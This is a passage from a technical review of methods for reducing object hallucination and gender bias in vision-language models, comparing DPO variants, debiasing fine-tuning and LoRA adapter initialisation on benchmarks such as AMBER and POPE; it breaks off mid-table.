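The methods were compared on AMBER, a set of 1,004 pictures with detailed object labels. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the picture. Preference tuning lowered this rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 34.7% to 34.3% with POVID, 32.2% with HALVA and 16.2% with RLAIF-V.

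RLAIF-V has a stricter limit than DPO's penalty, because the model has to produce a good answer before anyone can prefer it. If the model gives the correct answer one time in ten, two samples will include it 19% of the time, but at one time in a billion it will practically never enter the data. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), which also trains models on their own answers, suggests that the base model's abilities limit the quality of such data.

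### Making the corrections likely first

Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, combines expert corrections with an extra training stage. It has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about 4,800 pictures.
2. GPT-4V checks each sentence, rates how serious any hallucination is and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Ordinary training with LoRA makes the corrected answers likelier, along with a set of reference answers taken from RLAIF-V's data.
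4. DPO then starts from this new model and also uses it as the reference model.

The third step resembles advice from Rafailov and colleagues, who recommend training on the preferred answers first when the model that produced the preference pairs isn't available.

The DPO loss in the fourth step has two added terms. The first favours the correct answer with the original picture over the same answer with 30% of the pixels masked, so that the answer depends more on the picture. The second penalises the model if the correct answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Without the first term, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

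The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Coverage is the share of the objects in a picture that the description mentions.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 examples | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |
| LoRA stage only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO stage only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
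| OPA-DPO, both stages | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucination further than RLAIF-V, the previous best method, by 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench. These percentages are relative to the untuned model's rates, and the absolute differences are 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points. RLAIF-V still did better on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions, with a hallucination rate of 38% against 45% for Yang and colleagues' method.

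OPA-DPO's descriptions also leave out more. The LoRA stage alone slightly increased coverage, but the DPO stage then reduced it below its original level. On POPE's adversarial questions, the published accuracy and precision imply that correct answers rose from about 90% to 97% when the object was absent but fell from about 80% to 68% when it was present. Overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. As with Obliviate, part of the reduction in hallucination comes from the model saying less often that an object is present.

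### "Never", or only at a price

Yang and colleagues' argument for an absolute limit is that the KL divergence tends to infinity if the new model gives an answer some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it tends to zero. That is true, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The closed form gives the reward advantage that an answer needs to draw level with its rival:

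advantage = β × log(old odds against the answer)

| Odds of the correct answer at the start | Advantage needed, β = 0.1 | Advantage needed, β = 0.5 | Strength of updates once level, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 1 million | 1.38 | 6.91 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 2.07 | 10.36 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, odds that are 100 million times worse require only nine times the reward advantage. Under the standard formula that DPO assumes for relating rewards to preferences, an advantage of 2.07 means that people prefer the correct answer 89% of the time. That is a modest rate when the rejected answer describes something that isn't in the image.

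The limit is absolute only if the starting model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and a language model's output layer gives every token some probability above zero. Very small probabilities are normal for long answers. A 100-token description in which each token has a probability of 0.8 has an overall probability of about one in five billion. The limit therefore depends on how likely the correct answer is compared with other possible answers.

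Yang and colleagues also argue that updates fade almost at once for very unlikely answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *P2-DPO* that as the old probability approaches zero, the margin becomes infinite and the update vanishes. But this assumes that the new probability stays fixed. The old and new probabilities start out equal, however small they are, so the margin starts at 0 and grows only as the new model changes. Updates do weaken as the margin grows (last column of the table), but an answer that began at odds of one to a billion still gets updates of strength 0.11 by the time its odds are even, about a fifth of the initial 0.5.

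Real training may stop long before that point. DPO's derivation assumes that training reaches the best solution, which *f-PO* (2024) notes isn't guaranteed. Yang and colleagues found that plain DPO hardly changed the probabilities of 200 heavily corrected answers, whereas OPA-DPO raised them a lot. They attribute plain DPO's small effect to the penalty. But OPA-DPO's LoRA stage started with a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage and had no penalty, so it could move the model much further. The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.039 per token after plain DPO and 0.371 after both stages of OPA-DPO, with the LoRA stage alone accounting for 0.276. Repeating plain DPO with a higher learning rate or a smaller β would help show whether the penalty or the short training was the cause.

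Plain DPO also reduced hallucination without making the corrected answers noticeably more likely. The AMBER rate fell from 34.7% to 22.6%, presumably because the model's own errors became less likely. So a model can hallucinate less without learning the exact wording of a correction. HSA-DPO, which also relies on corrected errors, is further evidence that the limit isn't absolute. In LLaVA-1.5-13B it reached an AMBER rate of 13.4%, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%, although it used 8,000 examples and didn't first train the model to make the corrections likely.

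Still, the LoRA stage seems to make DPO more effective as well as reducing errors itself. In the 7B model, the LoRA stage alone cut the AMBER rate to 67% of its original value, and the DPO stage alone cut it to 65%. If each stage removed the same share of errors with or without the other, using both would give a rate of about 15%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The combination also beat this kind of prediction on both tests for the 13B model, but did slightly worse than predicted on Object HalBench for the 7B model.

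Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues, who describe the limit as a problem for DPO only. They prove that DPO can move probability to answers outside the reference model's range, because it never measures the penalty on the new model's own answers. Standard reinforcement learning does, which keeps the new model closer to the reference. On their account, DPO constrains the model less, which can let in bad answers as well as good ones.

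### Changing the price

If the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits what tuning can fix, a smaller β, which weakens that penalty, should allow more correction. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) tested several values of β in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. In their method, the model writes two answers, an object detector lists what is in the picture, and the answer with the lower CHAIRᵢ is preferred. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER hallucination rate was 35.0% before tuning, 18.4% with β = 0.5 and 14.7% with β = 0.2. Coverage fell from 51.7% to 48.7% and 46.6% respectively. Weakening the penalty therefore reduced invented objects, but the model also mentioned fewer real ones. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise found that a weaker penalty generally improved results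 in text-only models, up to a point.

Several of these studies applied one method to two base models, which allows a rough test of inheritance. In three cases, the base models differed in their AMBER hallucination rate before tuning:

| Method | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 34.7% → 11.6% | LLaVA-1.5-13B: 31.8% → 12.8% |
| Compagnoni and colleagues, β = 0.2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 35.0% → 14.7% | LLaVA-MORE-8B: 38.4% → 14.2% |
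| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: 39.1% → 38.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 29.0% → 24.9% |

In the first two rows, the worse base model ended up slightly better, so the initial gap does not appear to have carried over. In the third, the gap widened from 10 to 13 percentage points. The effect on both Qwen models was small, which fits the expectation that initial differences remain when training changes little. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because all three methods build at least some of their pairs from each model's own answers.

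### Injecting the errors a model tends to make

Yang and colleagues object to injected errors because they aren't the model's own. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, try to fix this by having the model imitate its own typical mistakes. Their method, APASI, works as follows:

1. The model describes a large set of pictures, and a program records which objects it tends to mention together.
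2. The program picks about a fifth of the sentences in each description, favouring later ones because hallucinations cluster there.
3. For each chosen sentence, it selects an object that often goes with the others but isn't in the description. The model then completes an opening such as "There is a chair" without seeing the picture.
4. The new sentences replace the old ones to form the rejected answer. The original description is the preferred answer, even if it contains hallucinations of its own.

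The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench fell from 51.0% to 38.1% with 23,000 pairs, and to 23.2% with 130,000. The result depended heavily on how realistic the errors were. Inserting random objects reduced the rate only to 44.4%, and swapping single words instead of whole sentences reduced it only to 49.6%. When the model wrote replacement sentences with no object to guide it, the rate rose to 66.7%. Using reference answers as the preferred answers made no difference, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the rejected answers.

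APASI checks that the injected object is missing from the model's description, but not that it is missing from the picture. If the model has overlooked a real chair, training can teach it not to mention chairs that are there. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage, which would reveal this.

### Looking in the right place and answering wrongly

Zhang and colleagues focus on cases where a model attends to the right part of a picture and still gives a wrong answer. They used TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs that marks where each answer appears. They selected the questions where LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to that area was at least 14 times its attention to the rest of the picture. The model answered 66.3% of these correctly. Preference tuning on RLHF-V's human corrections did not raise its accuracy, which was 65.7% afterward.

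P²-DPO trains on two kinds of preference pairs, all written by the model itself. In the first, the model writes the preferred answer from the picture plus an enlarged crop of the area it attended to, and the rejected answer from the picture with that area partly erased. In the second, it writes the preferred answer from the clear picture and the rejected answer from a noisy copy. An extra loss term rewards the model for becoming more confident in the preferred answer when it is given the crop. Accuracy on the selected TextVQA questions rose to 70.1%, so about 30% of the answers were still wrong.

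On AMBER, P²-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.7% in the main comparison, though Zhang and colleagues report 29.3% for the same method in another set of tests. RLHF-V's human corrections lowered it only to 34.5%. The same corrections slightly raised the rate in the newer Qwen2.5-VL models, from 39.1% to 39.5% in the 3B model and from 29.0% to 29.3% in the 7B model. Corrections to one model's mistakes may do little for a model that makes different ones.

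*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) also builds its preference pairs from visual cues and matches them to the model's own way of answering. The method reduced hallucination in several models and improved their scores on CV-Bench, a general test of visual ability. Methods that only sampled the model's answers left those scores unchanged or lowered them.

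### Captions as context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, argue that DPO doesn't teach a model to use the context it receives. The context here is mainly a correct caption supplied with the picture during training. They measure how much the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows when the model has this caption:

contextual preference gain = margin with caption − margin without caption

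The gain was close to zero after standard DPO, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less. Ko and colleagues therefore added one loss term that increases the gain and another that keeps the margin positive without the caption.

Their improvement over the strongest earlier method is small in absolute terms. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination was 2.5% with the earlier method and 1.6% with theirs. They report this as a 36% reduction, but on a test with 300 answers it would be about three answers. Supplying captions made a much larger difference than the new loss. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate was 52.7% before tuning, 27.4% after DPO without captions, 5.9% with captions, and 4.8% with both captions and the new loss.

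The link between contextual gain and hallucination may not be causal. When Ko and colleagues added only the term that raises the gain, hallucination stayed at 5.9% in LLaVA and rose from 2.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Hallucination fell only when they combined that term with the other one. Contextual gain also gives little evidence about whether a model neglects the picture, because both margins include the picture. OPA-DPO's picture term, which compares a clear picture with a masked one, addresses that problem more directly.

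### Other questions and other pictures

Most of these methods train heavily on descriptions, and the improvement often doesn't carry over to other kinds of questions. All the results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and reliance on language, and GQA contains questions that require reasoning about several things in a picture.

| Method | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Another kind of question |
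|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 52.7% → 7.8% | HallusionBench accuracy: 46.9% → 35.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 55.7% → 13.0% | POPE adversarial accuracy: 84.9% → 82.6% |
| APASI, 130,000 pairs | 51.0% → 23.2% | POPE F1: 85.9% → 85.0% |
| Ko and colleagues | 52.7% → 4.8% | HallusionBench accuracy: 46.9% → 47.0% |
| P²-DPO | 36.4% → 26.7% (AMBER) | POPE F1: 85.1% → 87.4% |
| Plain DPO, 180,000 pairs | 54.7% → 43.3% | GQA accuracy: 62.0% → 45.3% |

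P²-DPO is the only method in the table with a clear gain in both columns. Lu and colleagues raised APASI's POPE F1 to 87.4% by asking the model to describe the picture before answering. The same prompt raised the untuned model's F1 to 86.9%, so APASI's advantage was only half a point.

The last row comes from *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the loss of general ability to overfitting on easy pairs, where the rejected answer is obviously wrong. The method uses CLIP and LLaVA to estimate how easy each pair is, and gives easy pairs a larger β, which penalizes departures from the reference model more strongly. With this change, GQA accuracy fell only to 59.8%, and hallucination on Object HalBench fell further, to 39.7%.

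Improvement on one set of pictures doesn't guarantee improvement on another. DPO without captions reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate from 16.1% to 6.0% on Object HalBench but raised it from 35.5% to 39.9% on AMBER. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-13B, plain DPO lowered the rate from 56.3% to 39.0% on Object HalBench but raised it from 33.9% to 45.7% on AMBER. Coverage on AMBER also rose, from 52.4% to 61.9%, so the model was naming more objects, both real and invented. Both test sets consist of ordinary photographs, so a gain on either is weak evidence that a tuned model will hallucinate less on medical scans or satellite images, which differ far more from the training pictures.

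## Five ways of reducing gender bias in vision-language assistants

Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, measured gender bias in 22 open models that answer in text, then tried five ways of reducing it in five of them. Fine-tuning gave the best trade-off between reducing bias and keeping general ability. But it taught the models to be indifferent between "yes" and "no", not to recognise that a picture doesn't contain the answer. The researchers also measured the reduction in bias only on the kind of question they had used in training.

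### Questions a photograph can't answer

Girrbach and colleagues used 5,000 photographs of adults, half of women and half of men, and had another model filter out pictures that revealed a person's job. They asked the assistants about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills taken from CVs and 40 occupations. One question was "Can this person work independently?" Each question offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" in shuffled order. A photograph doesn't show any of these attributes, so the justified answer is "unsure".

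A model can answer "no" for everyone but give "yes" a higher probability for men, and this association may still surface in another task. The researchers therefore recorded the probability of "yes". For each attribute, they used a t-test to check whether the average probabilities for women and men differed by more than chance variation would explain, and they counted the model as biased if the p-value was below 0.001. A model's overall score is the share of attributes on which it counts as biased.

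This score doesn't reflect how large the differences are. Each of the five image sets has 500 pictures of each gender, so a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations is enough. If the probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pictures, the two averages have to differ by about 0.06, but only by 0.002 if the standard deviation is 0.01. Some of the difference may also come from clothing or backgrounds that vary with gender.

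### Occupations and the US labour market

All but one of the 22 models were biased on more than 60% of the traits. They tended to associate women with positive traits such as "friendly" and "creative", and men with negative ones such as "moody" and "arrogant". Most of the skills with a clear pattern leaned towards women, including multitasking and communicating effectively. Only leading and working under pressure consistently leaned towards men.

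The models' gender bias about occupations largely matched the share of women in each occupation in the US. They associated men with carpentry, where 3% of US workers are women, and women with hairdressing, where 92% are. In the InternVL2 and Bunny families, the rank correlation between a model's associations and the share of women in each occupation was above 0.7. Exceptions included "cleaner", which the models associated with men although 88% of US maids and housekeeping cleaners are women. Employment figures wouldn't justify the models' answers even when they match, because the questions were about who would be suited to a job, not who was likely to hold it.

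Some of the newer and stronger models were more biased. Three InternVL2 models showed bias on over 80% of occupations, while most LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models showed it on less than 40%. The largest InternVL2 model was also unusually cautious, preferring "unsure" for 57% of the questions, while 12 of the 22 models did so for less than 15%. A model can therefore give cautious answers even when its probabilities strongly associate occupations with gender.

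The four LLaVA-1.6 models provide some evidence on whether gender bias comes from the language model, which the Osaka study of CLIP encoders couldn't test. All four use the same encoder. The two built on the language model Vicuna were among the less biased on occupations, while the Mistral version was biased on 72% of occupations and the Nous Hermes 2 version on 80%. Girrbach and colleagues think the language model is the likely cause.

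Other models in the audit complicate this explanation. BakLLaVA combines the same encoder with an earlier version of Mistral but was biased on fewer than 40% of occupations. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-RLHF-7B have the same language model and similar encoders, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B was biased on 95% of skills and LLaVA-RLHF-7B on 10%. How a model is trained after its components are chosen evidently matters a great deal.

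### Making "yes" and "no" equally likely

To reduce the bias, Girrbach and colleagues trained models to minimise this loss:

loss = |*p*(yes) − 0.5| + |*p*(no) − 0.5|

The loss is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, which leaves nothing for "unsure":

| Yes | No | Unsure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.00 |

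A model that always answers "unsure" gets the same loss as one that always answers "yes". The researchers chose this target because many models initially gave "unsure" very little probability. They set the target at 0.5 so that a model couldn't succeed by making both answers unlikely without following the question format.

### Comparing the methods

They tried five methods on LLaVA-1.5-13B, two LLaVA-1.6 models, MobileVLM-7B and InternVL2-8B:

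- *Instructions.* A sentence in the prompt tells the model not to judge people by gender, race or appearance. This is the only method that doesn't use the loss.
- *Prompt tuning.* Training adjusts 20 extra vectors near the start of the prompt, and the model itself stays frozen.
- *Pruning.* The researchers delete between 10% and 50% of the attention heads and feed-forward channels in the language model. They choose parts that matter a lot to the bias loss and little to performance on MME, the general test of perception and reasoning. They estimate how much a weight matters by multiplying it by its gradient.
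- *Full fine-tuning.* All the weights in the language model's layers can change.
- *LoRA.* Training adds matrices of rank 128 to the same layers.

For the methods that involve training, the models were trained on half of the attributes and tested on the other half, with new question wordings and different pictures. The table shows averages over the five models. MMBench is another general test.

| Method | Traits with bias | Skills with bias | Occupations with bias | MMBench | MME |
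|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1,774 |
| Instructions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1,728 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 762 |
| Pruning, 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1,474 |
| Pruning, 20% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1,274 |
| Pruning, 30% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1,028 |
| Pruning, 40% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 929 |
| Pruning, 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 864 |
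| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1,470 |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1,532 |

Prompt tuning has the lowest bias scores, but mostly because it broke the models. MME asks pairs of yes-or-no questions in 14 categories, with up to 200 points per category. Random guessing would average 1,050 points, and giving the same answer every time would earn 700. A model that scores 762 barely uses the picture, so it has little opportunity to treat men and women differently.

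Pruning did more damage than fine-tuning for the same benefit or less. With 10% of the language model removed, the MME score was about the same as after full fine-tuning, but more bias remained in all three groups of attributes. Removing more of the language model didn't steadily reduce the bias. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, suggest that individual neurons often represent several concepts, so deleting those involved in bias also removes useful abilities.

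The test covered ten traits in each of five models, so each figure for traits comes from only 50 cases. Instructions reduced the number of biased cases from 43 to 40, LoRA to 28 and full fine-tuning to 19. Instructions also lowered MMBench scores slightly more than LoRA did.

LoRA achieved between 60% and 90% of full fine-tuning's reduction in bias, depending on the group of attributes. It caused about 40% of full fine-tuning's loss on MMBench and 80% of its loss on MME. Girrbach and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA for a cautious correction and full fine-tuning for a stronger one. They used the same learning rate for both, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so some of LoRA's milder effect may come from less thorough training rather than from low-rank updates themselves.

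### The model that became more biased

The effect of fine-tuning varied a lot between models. InternVL2-8B was the strongest of the five and the most biased. Fine-tuning halved its bias on traits and almost eliminated it on skills and occupations. LLaVA-1.5-13B was the least biased at the start, but the same kind of training made its score worse, and full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA. These results are evidence against the idea that a fine-tuned model simply inherits its base model's bias.

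Girrbach and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be too aggressive for a model with little bias. The t-test could also explain the result. Suppose the probability of "yes" originally differs by 0.02 between men and women, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across pictures. That is 0.1 standard deviations, too little to count as bias. Training then pulls all the probabilities closer together, and the difference falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.03. The difference is now 0.33 standard deviations, so the model counts as biased even though the difference in probability has halved. Reporting the differences in probability before and after training would show which explanation is right.

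### Indifference instead of uncertainty

In the examples Girrbach and colleagues show, fine-tuning left "yes", "no" and "unsure" with similar probabilities, although the loss rewards only the first two. They think this happened because the options were shuffled between the letters A, B and C. The model may have learned to spread its probability over the letters, whatever each stood for. That would also hurt it on other multiple-choice tests and could explain part of the drop on MMBench.

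A fine-tuned model can be less confident in a stereotype and still choose it. When asked whether a man in one picture could use logical approaches, one fine-tuned model still gave "yes" the highest probability, by a small margin. If the model always picks the most likely option, its answer is the same as before fine-tuning.

The correction extended to attributes that weren't in the training data, so the models learned more than a list of associations to avoid. But every test question had the same three options as the training questions, so the study doesn't measure how a fine-tuned model would describe a woman at a desk, or what career it would suggest to someone who sent it a photograph. Training on "unsure" as the correct answer would have been a useful comparison, since that is the answer the evidence supports.

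### A correction that beat LoRA and DPO

Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, found that fine-tuning helped less than adjusting the model's activations while it runs. They asked about groups instead of the person in the picture, such as which gender would do a better job as a computer scientist. The options included "male", "female", "both" and "equal", and an answer such as "both" or "equal" counted as fair. They prompted the model to treat any picture as a reference and not as strong evidence.

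They also measured how unevenly the model divided its probability between male and female, using the KL divergence from an even split. A model can answer "equal" and still give one gender a much higher probability than the other.

They compared plain LoRA training, a version of DPO and their own correction, RES-FAIR. The questions are about gender and come from PAIRS, a set of pictures that vary the person's gender and race in otherwise similar scenes. Each cell in the table gives the share of fair answers, then the KL divergence.

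| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | RES-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55%, 0.235 | 57%, 0.308 | 64%, 0.216 | 68%, 0.221 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77%, 0.201 | 68%, 0.215 | 70%, 0.101 | 84%, 0.096 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70%, 0.229 | 73%, 0.231 | 80%, 0.171 | 82%, 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75%, 0.116 | 80%, 0.208 | 80%, 0.039 | 86%, 0.027 |

LoRA raised the share of fair answers in three of the four models but made the split between male and female more uneven in all of them. The split also became more uneven in every test of these models on race and on a second dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the figures correspond to a split of roughly 74 to 26 before training, 81 to 19 after LoRA and 62 to 38 with RES-FAIR. LoRA made this model answer "equal" more often but also strengthened its preference for one gender over the other.

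The comparison doesn't show that LoRA itself is at fault, because the DPO version also trained LoRA matrices. The DPO version used a different loss, which made fair answers more likely than gendered ones and directly penalised an uneven split. Lan and colleagues describe the preferred and rejected answers for DPO but say little about the data for the plain LoRA run. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) also found that, in the free responses of text-only models, DPO usually reduced bias more than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that DPO works better because it trains on bad answers as well as good ones.

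RES-FAIR works on the last ten layers of the language model:

1. It takes intermediate vectors from each layer and passes them straight to the output layer, to see whether they produce a fair or a biased answer.
2. It averages the vectors that lead to fair answers and those that lead to biased ones, which gives two directions per layer.
3. When the model answers a new question, it removes the part of each layer's output that lies along the biased direction and strengthens the part along the fair one.

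For the third step, the researchers must have run a version of the published formula that kept more of the layer's original output. The formula as published projects that output onto the fair direction alone, which would turn every output into a multiple of the same vector and erase the information about the question and the picture. Yet accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell only from 80.12% to 80.01% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

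With badly chosen settings, the correction simply made words such as "equal" more likely, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "Fair fair." To check whether this also happened with the normal settings, Lan and colleagues asked four models 20 questions about real average differences between men and women, such as muscle mass. The correction changed each model's score by at most one correct answer, so the models weren't just calling everything equal. Lan and colleagues also took the two directions from one dataset and tested them on the other, though both datasets used the same style of question.

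The advantage over training is less certain in smaller models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of fair answers about gender on PAIRS was 51% after DPO and 55% with RES-FAIR, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across five runs. DPO did slightly better in a few of the other comparisons.

### From multiple choice to other tasks

The most direct test of whether such training carries over was done on models that take speech as input. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) used LoRA to train three of these models to choose stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept the encoder frozen, as is usual when fine-tuning vision-language models.

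On held-out questions from the same benchmark, Qwen2-Audio learned to choose the anti-stereotypical answer at least 99% of the time. When trained on a different benchmark instead, it chose that answer 41% of the time for female voices, down from 43% before training, and 59% of the time for male voices, up from 50%. After learning to give the neutral answer on one benchmark, LLaMA-Omni responded "None of the above" to over 70% of the questions on the other, although that wasn't an option. Training vision-language models to answer "unsure" could have a similar effect.

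Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks, such as career advice and bedtime stories. The training sometimes had the intended effect and sometimes changed other things, such as how much emotional support the model offered. Even after training against stereotypes, models sometimes suggested nursing to female voices and leadership roles in healthcare to male ones. The study used only 20 voices and four tasks, so small effects would be hard to detect.

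Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, show why multiple-choice results can mislead. Five recent models refused or gave no usable answer to 71% to 98% of sampled questions from the benchmark by Girrbach and colleagues. The researchers then attached a face photograph as if it were the user's own and asked for a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, but the characters' jobs depended on the user's gender, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women.

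All 20 models in the main test showed some bias of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender bias in the stories ranged from 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48 for InternVL3.5-14B. Hirota and colleagues also tested whether the models explained technical terms differently to different users, and whether they answered exam questions less accurately for some users. Correlations between a model's bias on different tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, so bias on one task is a poor predictor of bias on the others. As in the earlier comparison, a debiasing instruction helped only slightly, reducing bias in stories from 27.3 to 25.2.

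Some recent methods reduce bias in free text without changing the model's weights. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, shift the image vectors towards other social groups and combine the resulting word probabilities with the original ones. This reduced gender bias about occupations by 61% on one benchmark. In free descriptions, it reduced the difference in stereotyped wording between men and women by 38%. Asking the model to revise its answer, or removing a single bias direction from its activations, changed little in the free descriptions.

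An and colleagues instead weaken the gender information in the encoder's output, before it reaches the language model. They train a small network to split the image vectors into separate features, find features that are active for one group but not for others, and switch off the strongest of these. They report a 40–50% fall in gender bias for InternVL2-8B, with general ability intact. Removing the information early might help across many tasks, but their tests of models that answer in text again relied on questions with set answers.

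Free text is also harder to score. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how the model attends to the picture. It reports that LLaVA's score on captions rose from 0.67 to nearly 1, and interprets this as almost no gender bias. But by the paper's definition, a caption scores 0 if its gender word matches the person's label and 1 if it doesn't. A score near 1 would then mean that the captions nearly always get the gender wrong, so it can't be taken as evidence of less bias.

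A correction for gender may also affect other biases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten text-only models and found that reducing one kind of bias often changed others, sometimes for the worse. In tests by Hirota and colleagues, models with more gender bias on a task also tended to have more racial bias on it, with correlations from 0.49 for stories to 0.93 for exam questions. After training that targets only gender, however, a model's gender bias may no longer indicate how much other bias it has.

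## Low-cost adapters: what they do to hallucination and fairness

LoRA reduced gender bias in Girrbach and colleagues' experiments because they trained it with a loss aimed at that bias. Few adapters are trained this way. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) report that LoRA accounted for 48,007 of the 49,982 adapters whose settings they collected from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. People usually choose LoRA to save memory, and much of the research on it is meant to make it more efficient, accurate or reliable. Such improvements can leave hallucination and bias unchanged. The problems an adapter corrects depend mainly on its loss and training data, and much less on how many weights it trains.

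### An adapter with one direction

A rank-1 adapter can change a layer's output only along one line, which the matrix *B* sets. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) found that such adapters sometimes train badly, and proposed a better starting point called Gap-Init. They mainly used a version of BLIP-2 whose language model has 2.7 billion weights.

Inside this language model, the vectors that come from pictures and the vectors that come from text cluster in separate regions. The *modality gap* is the difference between the centres of the two clusters:

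*g* = mean text vector − mean image vector

Zhao and colleagues argue that early in training, a rank-1 adapter helps most by moving image vectors along *g*, towards the text. It can do this only if *B* points along *g*. But a single direction describes the gap only roughly. In their measurements, the strongest direction accounts for about 16% of how the gap varies between individual pictures and captions.

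A random direction will almost certainly miss *g*. In *d* dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/*d*. The vectors here have 2,560 dimensions, so the cosine is typically about 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. This matters because of the gradient for *A*:

gradient for *A* = *B*ᵀ*δx*ᵀ

Here *x* is the layer's input and *δ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Suppose *δ* and *B* both have length 1, and *δ* points along the gap. If *B* points the same way, *B*ᵀ*δ* is 1. If *B* points in a random direction, *B*ᵀ*δ* is about 0.02, and the first step is 50 times smaller.

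Gap-Init estimates *g* for each layer from 256 captioned images. It sets *B* to *g*, scaled to length 1, and *A* to zero. As in standard LoRA, the correction *BA* starts at zero, but *A* gets a strong gradient from the first step.

This probably does not explain why standard LoRA fails. The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes a random *B*, but standard LoRA, as they note themselves, starts with a random *A* and a *B* of zero, so *B* has no direction at first. Its first update is a sum of the *δ* vectors, each multiplied by *Ax*. If moving along the gap would lower the loss, *B* can take that direction immediately.

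One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. When they estimated the gap from Flickr30k, another collection of everyday photographs, instead of COCO, the score fell from 140.6 to 108.9, below standard LoRA's average of 135.4. A gap estimated from similar photographs should be much closer to the right direction than a random direction is, so it shouldn't score lower.

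### The most accurate adapter and the best POPE score

Zhao and colleagues compared Gap-Init with standard LoRA at ranks 1 and 8, and with PiSSA, an earlier method that initializes LoRA's matrices from the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about COCO images.

| Adapter | VQAv2 accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, random start | 15.58% | 50.1% |
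| Rank 8, random start | 50.39% | 94.8% |
| Rank 1, PiSSA | 63.35% | 86.9% |
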